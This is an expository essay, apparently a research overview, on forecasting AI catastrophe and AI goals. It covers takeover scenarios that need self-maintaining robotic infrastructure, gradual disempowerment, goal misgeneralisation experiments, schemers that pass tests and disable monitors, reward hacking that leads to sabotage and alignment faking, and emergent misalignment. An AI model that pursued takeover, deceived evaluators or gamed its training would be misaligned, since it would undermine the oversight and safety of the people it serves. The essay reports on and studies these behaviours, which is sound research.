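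A claim that nobody can test may be true, but if it is wrong, its defenders could not discover the error by observation.

### Steps that many routes share

An AI needs electricity, computer chips and repairs, all of which people currently provide. If it killed everyone tomorrow, it would soon stop running. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* concludes that an AI that intends to rule the world without people must first have machines that can maintain and replace themselves, whichever weapon it uses.

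The essay describes a version in which an AI without superintelligence or exotic technology gains control of one country through human figureheads. It then has robots in that country build more robots. This might take about a year by the essay's estimate, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The system would eventually have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. That growth would be hard to hide, and until it was complete, other countries could attack the system.

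A planner who accepts this can watch for possible warning signs, such as chip factories that run without staff, robot factories that mostly supply other robot factories, and data centres with their own power stations and repair machines. The planner could also estimate how long the world's data centres would keep working if every technician stayed at home. If the answer is a few weeks, an AI that wants to keep running has a strong reason not to kill the technicians. That reason largely disappears once the data centres could run for several years without them.

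The chess analogy doesn't suggest any of this. People find a step that several routes share by writing the routes out and comparing them, even if they think each one is unlikely.

The essay lists several exceptions. Nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves, might let an AI build what it needs quickly and out of sight. If every home had a robot, people would already have built what the AI needs. An AI might also rule by enslaving people, or it might kill everyone and itself. The last case shows that whether an AI needs this shared step depends on its motive, because an AI that cared only about finishing some short task might not mind shutting down afterwards.

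Companies have good commercial reasons to automate mines and factories, so the warning signs could also appear without a misaligned AI, which would make a real threat harder to recognize. By the time the signs became alarming, many people's livelihoods might depend on the machines.

A defender of the general view can reply more simply that every one of these routes begins when someone builds a very capable misaligned AI, and that preventing this requires no theory about robots. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lends this some support. It maps several kinds of AI catastrophe step by step and marks where people could intervene. For a sudden takeover, the main measures come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. Chin thinks this is why people who fear a sudden takeover write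 few concrete scenarios. They want either to prevent superintelligence or to align it, and both would work whatever weapon the AI might use.

The reply is convincing if people can and will stop in time. If they don't, a planner who has studied only the first step has no fallback plan. AI's dependence on human technicians might then be one of the few advantages people still have.

### Catastrophe without an attacker

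In cybersecurity, "threat modelling" implies an attacker. Chin prefers "risk pathway modelling" because some AI risks involve no clear attacker at all. The chess analogy also includes an opponent, so anyone who reasons from it assumes a particular kind of threat.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of harm, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and less visible ones that exist because institutions need people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that small improvements in AI could weaken both, "without any coordinated power-seeking", because machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role.

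For example, a government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If most of its money came from companies run by AI, it would lose that reason, though it might still care about its citizens for others. This could happen without anyone planning it, if each company replaces staff because its rivals have done so and each ministry takes an AI's advice because the advice is better.

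In Chin's version, people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to survive. The measures needed are almost the opposite of those for a sudden takeover. The danger is hard to remove at its source because people want AI systems that are good at many tasks, so most of the work comes later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates decisive risks, in which one event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones. Chin describes an accumulative risk as a series of lesser disruptions that weaken a society until some critical event causes a disaster. Chin compares this to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion. Investigators traced the crash to one very large sell order and the selling by high-speed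 trading programs that followed. As far as anyone knows, no program was trying to crash the market. Firms had spent years automating their trading before the collapse, which took minutes. Nobody permanently lost control of anything, so the case illustrates only how such a failure might unfold.

A planner who expects an attack would test each model for hidden goals, guard the data centres and keep an off switch ready. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every model might pass the tests, and using the switch might never seem reasonable, because hospitals and banks would rely on the systems it turned off. Some of these systems would do exactly what their developers wanted, so they would not be misaligned.

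The forecast that "it will win" depends on specific details, namely that the AI is an agent and that people stand in the way of its goal. This undermines the claim that the details don't matter. Anyone who assumes these details hold in every case may prepare for one kind of disaster and think they have prepared for all of them.

Defenders of the general view have two good answers. The first is that gradual disempowerment is itself vague, and Dubber and Lazar include it in their complaint. Extinction is a definite outcome, but it is unclear how much influence people would have to lose to count as disempowered. The second is that halting AI development would prevent both disasters. However, a ban on superintelligence alone might not prevent gradual disempowerment, because ordinary systems would keep improving and spreading, and Kulveit and colleagues think those could be enough to cause it.

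### Why concrete stories are rare, and what a wrong one can do

Despite the case for specific accounts, people have written few of them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has published some himself, suggests several reasons. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people doubt its value and write something more abstract. It is often unclear how anyone would use a finished account. Writing one takes a long time, and some reader with the right background will still find an obvious mistake, which others may then use to discredit the writer's whole view. Many of the people most interested in the subject also expect AI to improve so fast that they see little to describe.

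*AI 2027* attempts to give a specific account anyway. It follows a fictional company month by month and has two endings, in one of which the AI kills almost everyone. Like any long story, it is very unlikely to come true in full, but it can still be useful if it is specific enough for people to find its errors.

A specific account of harm can show where two sides disagree. In *AI 2027*, AI systems improve AI research, and the results make further research faster. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed this process. They replied that improving a system's design would not remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying it. Readers can now look for evidence about those obstacles, which is more productive than arguing over whether AI is "dangerous".

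A story can also suggest a safety measure that doesn't depend on its ending. Chin illustrates a sudden takeover with a fictional scenario in which an AI makes biological weapons and drones, as the AI in *AI 2027* also does. Chin accepts that readers may find the exact route unrealistic. But the proposed halt comes at the stage of automated AI research, well before any weapons, so it would make sense even if the later events were entirely unrealistic. Similarly, a fire drill has to assume a fire in some particular place, but people who have practised leaving by the back stairs will still know the way if a real fire starts elsewhere.

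Specific forecasts, unlike vague ones, can also be scored. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects were not even in the right direction overall, and that Kokotajlo conceded this. A reader of *AI 2027* should therefore give more weight to its forecasts about AI systems than to its forecasts about how governments and the public will respond, although one essay is a small sample.

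One vivid story may distract planners from the others. Someone who prepared only for *AI 2027* would watch a few leading laboratories closely and might miss the slow changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Planners can avoid this by comparing stories that make different assumptions and looking for measures that help in several of them.

People on both sides have begun to do this. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are drafting a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, and that they care more about common ground on policy than about shared beliefs. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety research as measures that both camps support. The two camps have fairly definite but incompatible views of how AI will affect the world, so the case for those measures doesn't depend on which view is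 right.

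## How far an AI's goals can be predicted from its training

Developers choose an AI system's training tasks, record its scores and can run the whole training process again. Even with this information, they may be unable to tell what goal the system has ended up with, because the same scores can fit more than one goal, as in Soares's example of helping and flattering.

### Why training leaves the goal open

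Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, lists three rules that a small neural network might learn if it is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always near the top-right corner. It might go to the cheese wherever it is. It might head for the top-right corner and go for the cheese only after getting there. Or it might take cheese in that corner and avoid cheese anywhere else.

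All three rules earn full marks in the training mazes, so the score does not favour any of them. The rules lead to different moves only when the cheese is somewhere else, which never happens in training. This is called underdetermination, meaning the evidence fits several answers and does not settle which is right.

The number of rules that fit the training data is usually enormous. If training leaves out just ten situations, and the system has two options in each, then 1,024 rules (2 to the tenth power) behave perfectly in training but differ outside it. Adding more examples of situations already covered would not eliminate any of these rules.

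Probability theory gives the same result. To compare two goals, an observer multiplies his initial odds by how many times more likely the behaviour he has seen is under one goal than under the other. If both goals would produce exactly that behaviour, he multiplies by one, and his odds stay the same. Someone who began by thinking the network was three times as likely to be seeking the cheese as the corner should still think so after watching it solve every training maze.

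Several rules can fit the same training data, so something besides the data must affect which one the network learns. Inductive bias is the tendency of training to produce some of these rules rather than others. It depends on the network's design, the training method and what the network learned earlier. Predicting a goal from training therefore requires knowing the bias as well as the data.

Even careful training can leave an AI's goals underdetermined. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), engineers train an AI to label things and supply only correct labels. The AI may learn to give the correct label or the label the engineers would give. These differ only where the engineers would be wrong, which is also where they would most like the AI's help. The paper proves more generally that when training is ambiguous between goals, it may produce the wrong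 one. The proof doesn't establish how often this will happen or which wrong goal to expect.

### What the game-playing agents learned

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied the problem experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent could do equally well by seeking the coin, moving right or seeking the wall.

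The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This suggested that its goal wasn't the coin, but it could have been trying either to move right or to reach the wall. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right each time.

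The training method uses an "actor", which picks the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic had learned something different from the actor. It gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Anyone using these estimates to infer the agent's goal would have expected it to stop at the wall.

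Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. To distinguish this from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the system's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule. They calculated this exactly in a small grid. The probability that an agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for one that went to the goal's old location and about 0.07 for one that got stuck. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments.

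In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, which required keys. The training levels had many chests and few keys. When the researchers reversed this, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. It had apparently learned to seek keys even when they didn't help it earn the reward.

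Changing the training data easily changed these proxy goals. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level sought coins anywhere in it. A developer can therefore remove an ambiguity with little effort, but only after thinking of it. Good scores don't reveal the ambiguity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides levels into those that can be used to distinguish the true goal from a proxy and those that cannot. In its two cheese-finding games, every training method scored well on the second kind, regardless of the mix of levels used in training.

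The learned goals were also less simple than they are usually described. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco's cheese-finding networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It sometimes ignored the cheese, as the standard account of the experiment would suggest, but it reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close by. A statistical model that used only three distances, including the distance to the cheese, predicted the network's choice correctly 82.4% of the time. Saying that the network's goal was to reach the corner is therefore too simple, and even the statistical model was wrong about more than one choice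 in six.

### Predicting the goal before the test

In all these cases, the researchers identified an agent's goal by testing it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to work out the goal from the agent's training history. They trained 298 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as red crosses or black rings. Many of the agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects, using 276 different pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first.

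The researchers first had to check that the agents had stable preferences, since nothing in training required any. They gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict held-back choices. For agents trained without extra objects to distract them, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of pairs. Most of the 1,024 rules in the earlier example would look like random behaviour, so this is evidence that inductive bias strongly favours rules that resemble goals.

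The prediction method gives each feature, such as "red" or "cross", a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. The larger the gap in value between two objects, the more reliably the agent picks the one with the higher value. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed ceiling, and most of the increase goes to the features that the network learns fastest.

Suppose the ceiling is 4, and the network learns "cross" three times as fast as "red", and "ring" twice as fast as "red". Training on red crosses brings "cross" to 3 and "red" to 1. If the next stage rewards red rings, they start at 1 because they are red, so training adds only 3 more, 2 to "ring" and 1 to "red". The agent now values crosses at 3 and rings at 2, although its most recent training rewarded only rings. It would choose a blue cross over a blue ring about 73% of the time. If the two stages were reversed,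 it would prefer the ring.

These figures are invented, but Brown and Young found both effects in real agents. Early goals persisted through later training, and changing the order of training could change an agent's preferences. Order mattered less overall than the example may suggest, since a version of the method that ignored it predicted preferences nearly as well. The full method used 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, each with 4.8 million parameters. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two.

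This is good evidence that an AI's goals can follow from its training in ways that people can learn to predict. However, Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training method, in mazes whose shapes and colours they had chosen, so they knew in advance which features a goal could be about. Nobody has a list of those features for a language model trained on much of the internet.

Brown and Young's results also show that one experiment can be a poor guide to another. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same thing in a simpler maze. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. A forecaster who relied on the earlier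 work to predict that their networks would follow colour would often have been wrong.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares base their best-known argument for unpredictability on human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that produced more copies of themselves. Our ancestors often lacked energy-rich food, so those who enjoyed sugar and fat tended to leave more descendants. People inherited the enjoyment but not a wish to spread their genes. Now that they can make whatever they like, they eat ice cream and use contraception. This is why Soares compares foreseeing an AI's goals to foreseeing ice cream.

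Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison, with food and love as the proxies. They suggest that a system might learn a proxy instead of the real objective because the proxy can be simpler and can give feedback more often. A meal is rewarding at once, whereas a person's number of grandchildren becomes clear only after decades.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay whose author, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expects advanced AI to kill everyone, objects that evolution got what it selected for, since selection rewards survival and people go to great lengths to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book to help them do so. But selection favors survival only as far as it leads to reproduction, which is how genes spread. Many people who could afford large families choose to have one child or none, which is hard to explain if evolution gave them the goal of spreading their genes.

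A more careful objection is that evolution had no fixed objective to pass on. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* treats fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not as the thing selected. The favoured traits change with the climate, the predators and the available food. A developer can reward the same thing throughout training, so a trained AI should be more likely to end up pursuing it. One reader who replied to the post accepted most of its facts about evolution but still considered natural selection a reasonable analogy. The reader has a point, because the CoinRun agent was rewarded for the same thing in every level and still learned to move right.

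Others think the analogy compares AI training with the wrong process. Evolution selected genomes, which build brains that then learn from experience, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network directly. If training is more like learning within one lifetime, a person's taste for ice cream is unsurprising, because he tried some and enjoyed it. Kokotajlo considers both processes and finds that neither gave people its own target as their goal. Most people don't devote their lives to having descendants or to pleasure. They also care about their reputation, their work and being honest.

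Evolution is a single case, and it had no engineers to notice a problem and change the environment. It still shows that a long and powerful selection process can produce minds with aims quite different from what it selected for. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted those aims, because an observer who knew that early humans were short of calories could have predicted that their descendants would like rich, sweet food, even without predicting a specific food such as ice cream.

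### Six guesses about one imaginary AI

*AI Goals Forecast* tries to predict the goals of Agent-3, an AI system in the *AI 2027* story, from its training. Agent-3 can do the work of a human research engineer, and its developers run 200,000 copies of it. About 95% of their research effort goes into making it more capable. Other AI systems do most of the scoring, and for a small share of its tasks they judge its answers against a document that describes how it should behave. Kokotajlo considers six kinds of goal it might have.

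The AI might adopt the goals in the document, since training refers to the document directly. But the scoring systems make mistakes, and if they cannot distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty, training will reward the AI for appearing honest.

Agent-3 might instead do what its developers intended, even where they wrote the document badly, since it understands people well enough to notice such cases. But it could understand an intention without sharing it, and hundreds of employees may not all intend the same thing. Their intentions also affect the scores less directly than the document does.

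Agent-3 might also pursue a distorted version of either. Following a rule against threatening users would not lose it points, so that rule could survive training intact. A rule against helping with unethical projects would make it refuse some tasks and lose points, so training might weaken that rule. "Always be honest" might come to allow statements that are true but misleading. Kokotajlo doubts whether a misaligned AI would still think about its goals in the document's terms.

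A simple argument for expecting reward-seeking is that if Agent-3 aims at anything else, it will sometimes score less than it could have, and training will push it towards aiming at the score. But such conflicts may be too rare to matter, and training eventually stops. Similarly, most people are not obsessed with their brain's reward system, though some drug addicts come close. Developers could also set traps in which Agent-3 would earn a high score for doing something the document plainly forbids.

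If the goal is a proxy, it might be left over from an early stage of training. Kokotajlo imagines that Agent-3 first learned to use computers by playing thousands of video games, many of which display a score. Years later, a counter on the screen might distract it from its work. He also counts as proxies things that are useful for almost any task, such as resources and knowledge, because Agent-3 might come to want them for their own sake, as the agent in the chest game did with keys. The objection is that the intended goals would also have earned high scores in training, so it isn't clear why training would produce a proxy instead.

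The last group contains everything else. Agent-3 might imitate the machines in science fiction it has read, or reason its way to its own moral philosophy. If an objective morality exists, Agent-3 might discover and obey it. Nearly all conceivable goals belong in this group, but it is hard to explain why training would produce any particular one.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated the probability that a given kind of goal would "feature prominently" in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. They did the same for two ways of combining goals. In a weighted compromise, the AI always balances several goals against each other. In an if-else compromise, it pursues different goals in different circumstances.

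| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including useful means | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

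The columns add up to more than 100% because several goals can be prominent at once. For the six kinds of goal alone, Kokotajlo's figures add up to 260% and those of the other two men to 250% each. This means that Kokotajlo expects 2.6 kinds to be prominent on average and the other two expect 2.5, so all three think Agent-3 will probably have a mixture of goals.

Three members of one team considered the same arguments about the same imaginary system and still disagreed about which goals it would have, so the arguments evidently do not settle the question. Kokotajlo thinks reward-seeking is ten times as likely to be prominent as Larsen does, and Lifland thinks the written specification is eight times as likely to be prominent as Larsen does. Some of the spread may come from different views of how much influence makes a goal "prominent". Kokotajlo describes the team as extremely uncertain,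 and the figures are guesses with no calculation behind them. They also date from April 2025 and assume a company that puts very little effort into alignment. Developers who tested for these goals and changed the training in response might get a different mixture.

### Motives that training cannot tell apart

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat an AI as a collection of patterns of computation that influence what it does. A pattern is selected, meaning it gains influence, when the behaviour it causes earns reward. Predicting which patterns a trained AI will have therefore means working out which ones would cause behaviour that gets them selected.

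The motives of an AI that writes software can be directed at any point along a chain of causes and effects. Its code passes tests and gets a high score from the grading program, which leads to reward. Reward strengthens the patterns responsible, and those patterns influence what the AI does after deployment. Those actions then affect the world.

A fitness-seeker wants reward, or the influence that comes from it. A schemer wants something further along the chain, such as a world full of paperclips, and seeks influence as a means to that. A kludge has a mix of aims from early in the chain, perhaps passing tests in some tasks and flattering the grader in others.

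Suppose that one of the tests contains a mistake, so that only wrong code passes it. An ideal fitness-seeker, schemer and kludge would all write the wrong code. The fitness-seeker wants the reward, the schemer wants to keep its influence and the kludge wants to pass the test. They behave identically in training but might behave very differently in use. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever training would have rewarded, though Mallen and Shlegeris admit that this is ambiguous once training is over. A schemer would seek lasting power, for example by disabling the systems that monitor it. A kludge might behave much as before, or it might also seek power, depending on which aims it is made of.

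Developers can separate some of these motives by credibly offering an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants only reward should accept, even if it knows they will then retrain it. A schemer should refuse, because retraining would take away its influence. If developers reject every AI that accepts, they remove the reward-seekers but not the schemers, who have good reason to pass any test they recognise. Testing behaviour before release could therefore favour the most dangerous motive, unless developers can also detect it by other means.

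All three motives can fit training perfectly, so inductive bias again determines which one an AI learns. There are far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to scheme. But one reader objected that such counts are worthless without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. The maze experiments support that objection, because the agents mostly learned sensible rules even though there are vastly more erratic ones. A reward-seeker also doesn't have to work out how reward serves some distant end, and training may favour this shorter reasoning.

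Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a different account of the bias. A language model first learns to simulate many characters from text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, people could predict much about the model by asking what such a character would do. Language models' goals would then be more human, and easier to guess, than those of an agent that starts from random weights. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* accepts this as a first approximation but points out that two systems with different aims can still behave alike on almost all ordinary inputs. It suggests looking for differences inside the network and in situations designed to make the aims conflict.

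Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect real systems to fit their training perfectly. Many current AI models finish training without ever having tried certain kinds of cheating that would have raised their scores, so training never reinforces that cheating. Mallen and Shlegeris also think their own model would be of little use if each step of training depended heavily on the steps before it. Brown and Young's agents showed some of this dependence, but not much.

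A more serious gap is reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own motives and revises them. The model's lead author has since written that the model leaves this out, and that it might be the main cause of powerful systems' motives. The human precedent is discouraging, because selection among our ancestors explains why people want status and children but not why some become monks. Much of what people want comes from culture, and AI systems that share memories could develop something similar after training ends.

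### Exact goals, kinds of goal and unintended goals

Nobody can predict exactly what a misaligned AI will want. Mini and colleagues studied a network with one simple task and could watch it in thousands of mazes, but they still could not predict exactly when it would go for the cheese. A larger system may not even have an exact goal. Kokotajlo notes that two friends who profess the same values can disagree sharply about strange cases in a philosophy class. An AI's goals may likewise be stable in familiar situations but depend on accidents of its history in very unfamiliar ones, such as a first opportunity to take power from people.

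Predicting the kind of goal is more realistic. Brown and Young did this for agents in mazes, using a list of possible features and hundreds of agents to learn from. Developers of large models have neither, but they often build a new model by training an old one further, so the old model's behaviour is evidence about the new one's, at least until the training changes. They can also examine a model's internal workings. Mini and colleagues found eleven groups of numbers in their network that tracked the position of the cheese, and by changing a single number they could often send the network to a different part of the maze. For now, predictions about the most capable systems are limited to a short list of candidate goals, and informed people disagree widely about how likely each one is.

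The easiest prediction is that some part of an AI's goals will be unintended. The forecasters' table has four rows for goals that the developers did not intend: distorted versions, reward, proxies and "other". The chance that at least one of these will be prominent cannot be lower than the highest figure in the four rows, which is 70% for Kokotajlo, 90% for Larsen and 50% for Lifland. If the four were independent, the chances would be about 96%, 99% and 90%. They are surely not independent, so these higher figures are only a rough guide, but they are close together even though the three forecasters disagree tenfold about reward-seeking.

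Part of the reason is that the claim is so weak. It would be true of an AI that flatters its users slightly too often, as well as one that wants every chip factory on Earth, even if the intended goals were also prominent. Randomly placing 2% of the coins in CoinRun also showed that an unintended goal can be easy to correct once someone has noticed it.

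## What experiments and incidents show about AI motives

Since 2025, researchers have been able to watch unintended motives appear in large language models as well as in small game-playing agents. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their systems broke rules outside the laboratory. Each case can be examined for whether anyone foresaw the motive and whether anyone could identify it afterwards. People may easily recognise a motive that nobody expected, or be unable to confirm one that they had expected for years.

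### Insecure code and broad hostility

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished language models, or trained them further, on a small set of examples of insecure code. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer that contained a security weakness. The users had not asked for the weaknesses, and the assistant never mentioned them.

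*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied in response to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training in one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

Before publication, the team reportedly surveyed experts, who found the result highly unexpected. This suggests that few developers were preparing for it. The survey doesn't show that the effect was unpredictable in principle, because the experts may never have considered the question, rather than having predicted a different result.

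*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a version of the Qwen model built for programming. It did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose. The harm therefore seems to come less from the code than from what the code implies about the assistant writing it. Someone who secretly puts weaknesses into a stranger's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and the models may have made the same generalisation.

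This explanation is incomplete. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes models trained on aesthetic or scatological preferences, without any malicious content. Taste in art has no obvious connection to a willingness to harm people, but a grading model classified 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned after the aesthetic training. The rate was 4.5% (47 of 1,039) after the scatological training, and an earlier study of misaligned code found a rate of 4.0%.

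It is also unclear whether these models acquired a new goal. A model can give a hostile answer to one question without consistently pursuing any goal. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed. It also warns that researchers who rely on a single rate can mistake lost ability for a change in behaviour.

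Developers can easily miss the change. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the result. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python text, which resembled its training data. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous recipes, all for fish dishes. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who hadn't seen the recipes would have no reason to ask about fishing.

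The same difficulty affects attempts to repair a model. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment on their test to 0.1% by training an affected model on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues gave affected models up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and found that questions with programming cues could still bring the misalignment back.

### Cheating in training and a changed instruction

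Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of its effects in production training. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the main result was that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research, pretend to be aligned and reason about harmful goals.

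Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that other researchers can train. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests that a correct program would fail, then hinted at ways to pass without solving the problem. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

The researchers then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. One score came from a scenario in which an AI at a trading firm learns that the firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The AI can invent a violation. The average was between 0.25 and 0.36 in each run that produced a cheating model, and it rose as the cheating began. It did not rise in models that never learned to cheat.

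Changing the instructions during training prevented most of this misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. It still learned to cheat, but its misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. This technique, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable remedy they tried. Cheating with permission isn't disobedience, so learning to do it need not lead to other misbehavior.

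Prediction partly succeeded here. If cheating does harm because of what it implies about the model that cheats, then giving the model permission to cheat should prevent the harm, and in these experiments it did. The result also shows that forecasters need to know more than which behaviour earned reward, since similar behaviour can lead to models with different characters.

Jose and Stastny's attempt to give permission in advance had a less predictable result. They trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. Anyone who relied on its stated views would have expected it, after learning to cheat, to be less misaligned than cheating models that had never seen the documents. It was more misaligned, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

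Other documents worked as intended. When they linked cheating with particular ethical opinions, a model that later learned to cheat also adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the one between cheating and being untrustworthy.

It is not yet clear how widely inoculation prompting works. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still misbehave when a later instruction resembled the one from training, even if it meant the opposite.

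### Forecasting a change of character

Marks and colleagues propose that a language model learns to imitate many characters and that later training selects one of them. If they are right, researchers might be able to find those characters inside the network. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal numbers into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time.

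Researchers compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, and narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly affected misalignment. They named the most important one the "toxic persona" because it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models and traced them to web pages with recurring stories about villains and domination.

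The toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones without error among the models that Wang and colleagues examined. It also gave earlier warning than the misalignment test. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already much more active, although the model still scored 0% on the test. The test detected a problem only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

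However, developers can take this reading only after training a model. Wang and colleagues also found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and they acknowledge that finding an unknown problem would be harder.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are meant to give a warning before training. Each vector is a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as being evil. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) says that the researchers found a strong correlation between how far training moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. They proposed measuring training data against the vectors to flag suspicious datasets in advance. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), they also showed that this can identify data that will give a model a particular persona. They found that training on mathematics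 problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined towards evil, which would have been hard to guess from reading the data.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested such predictions on a larger scale. They fine-tuned 17 language models on 32 datasets and checked for 16 kinds of failure, including flattery and deception. A forecaster had to estimate in advance how likely a given dataset was to make a given failure significantly more common in a given model. The researchers developed their method on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets they hadn't used to develop it.

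Leading AI models did badly when the researchers just showed them 100 training examples and asked for a forecast. The researchers scored forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher probability to a random case in which the failure appeared than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best of these models scored 0.65. The researchers' own method scored 0.80. It has an AI model study the dataset and rate how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour, then uses a simple statistical formula to combine the ratings with past failure rates.

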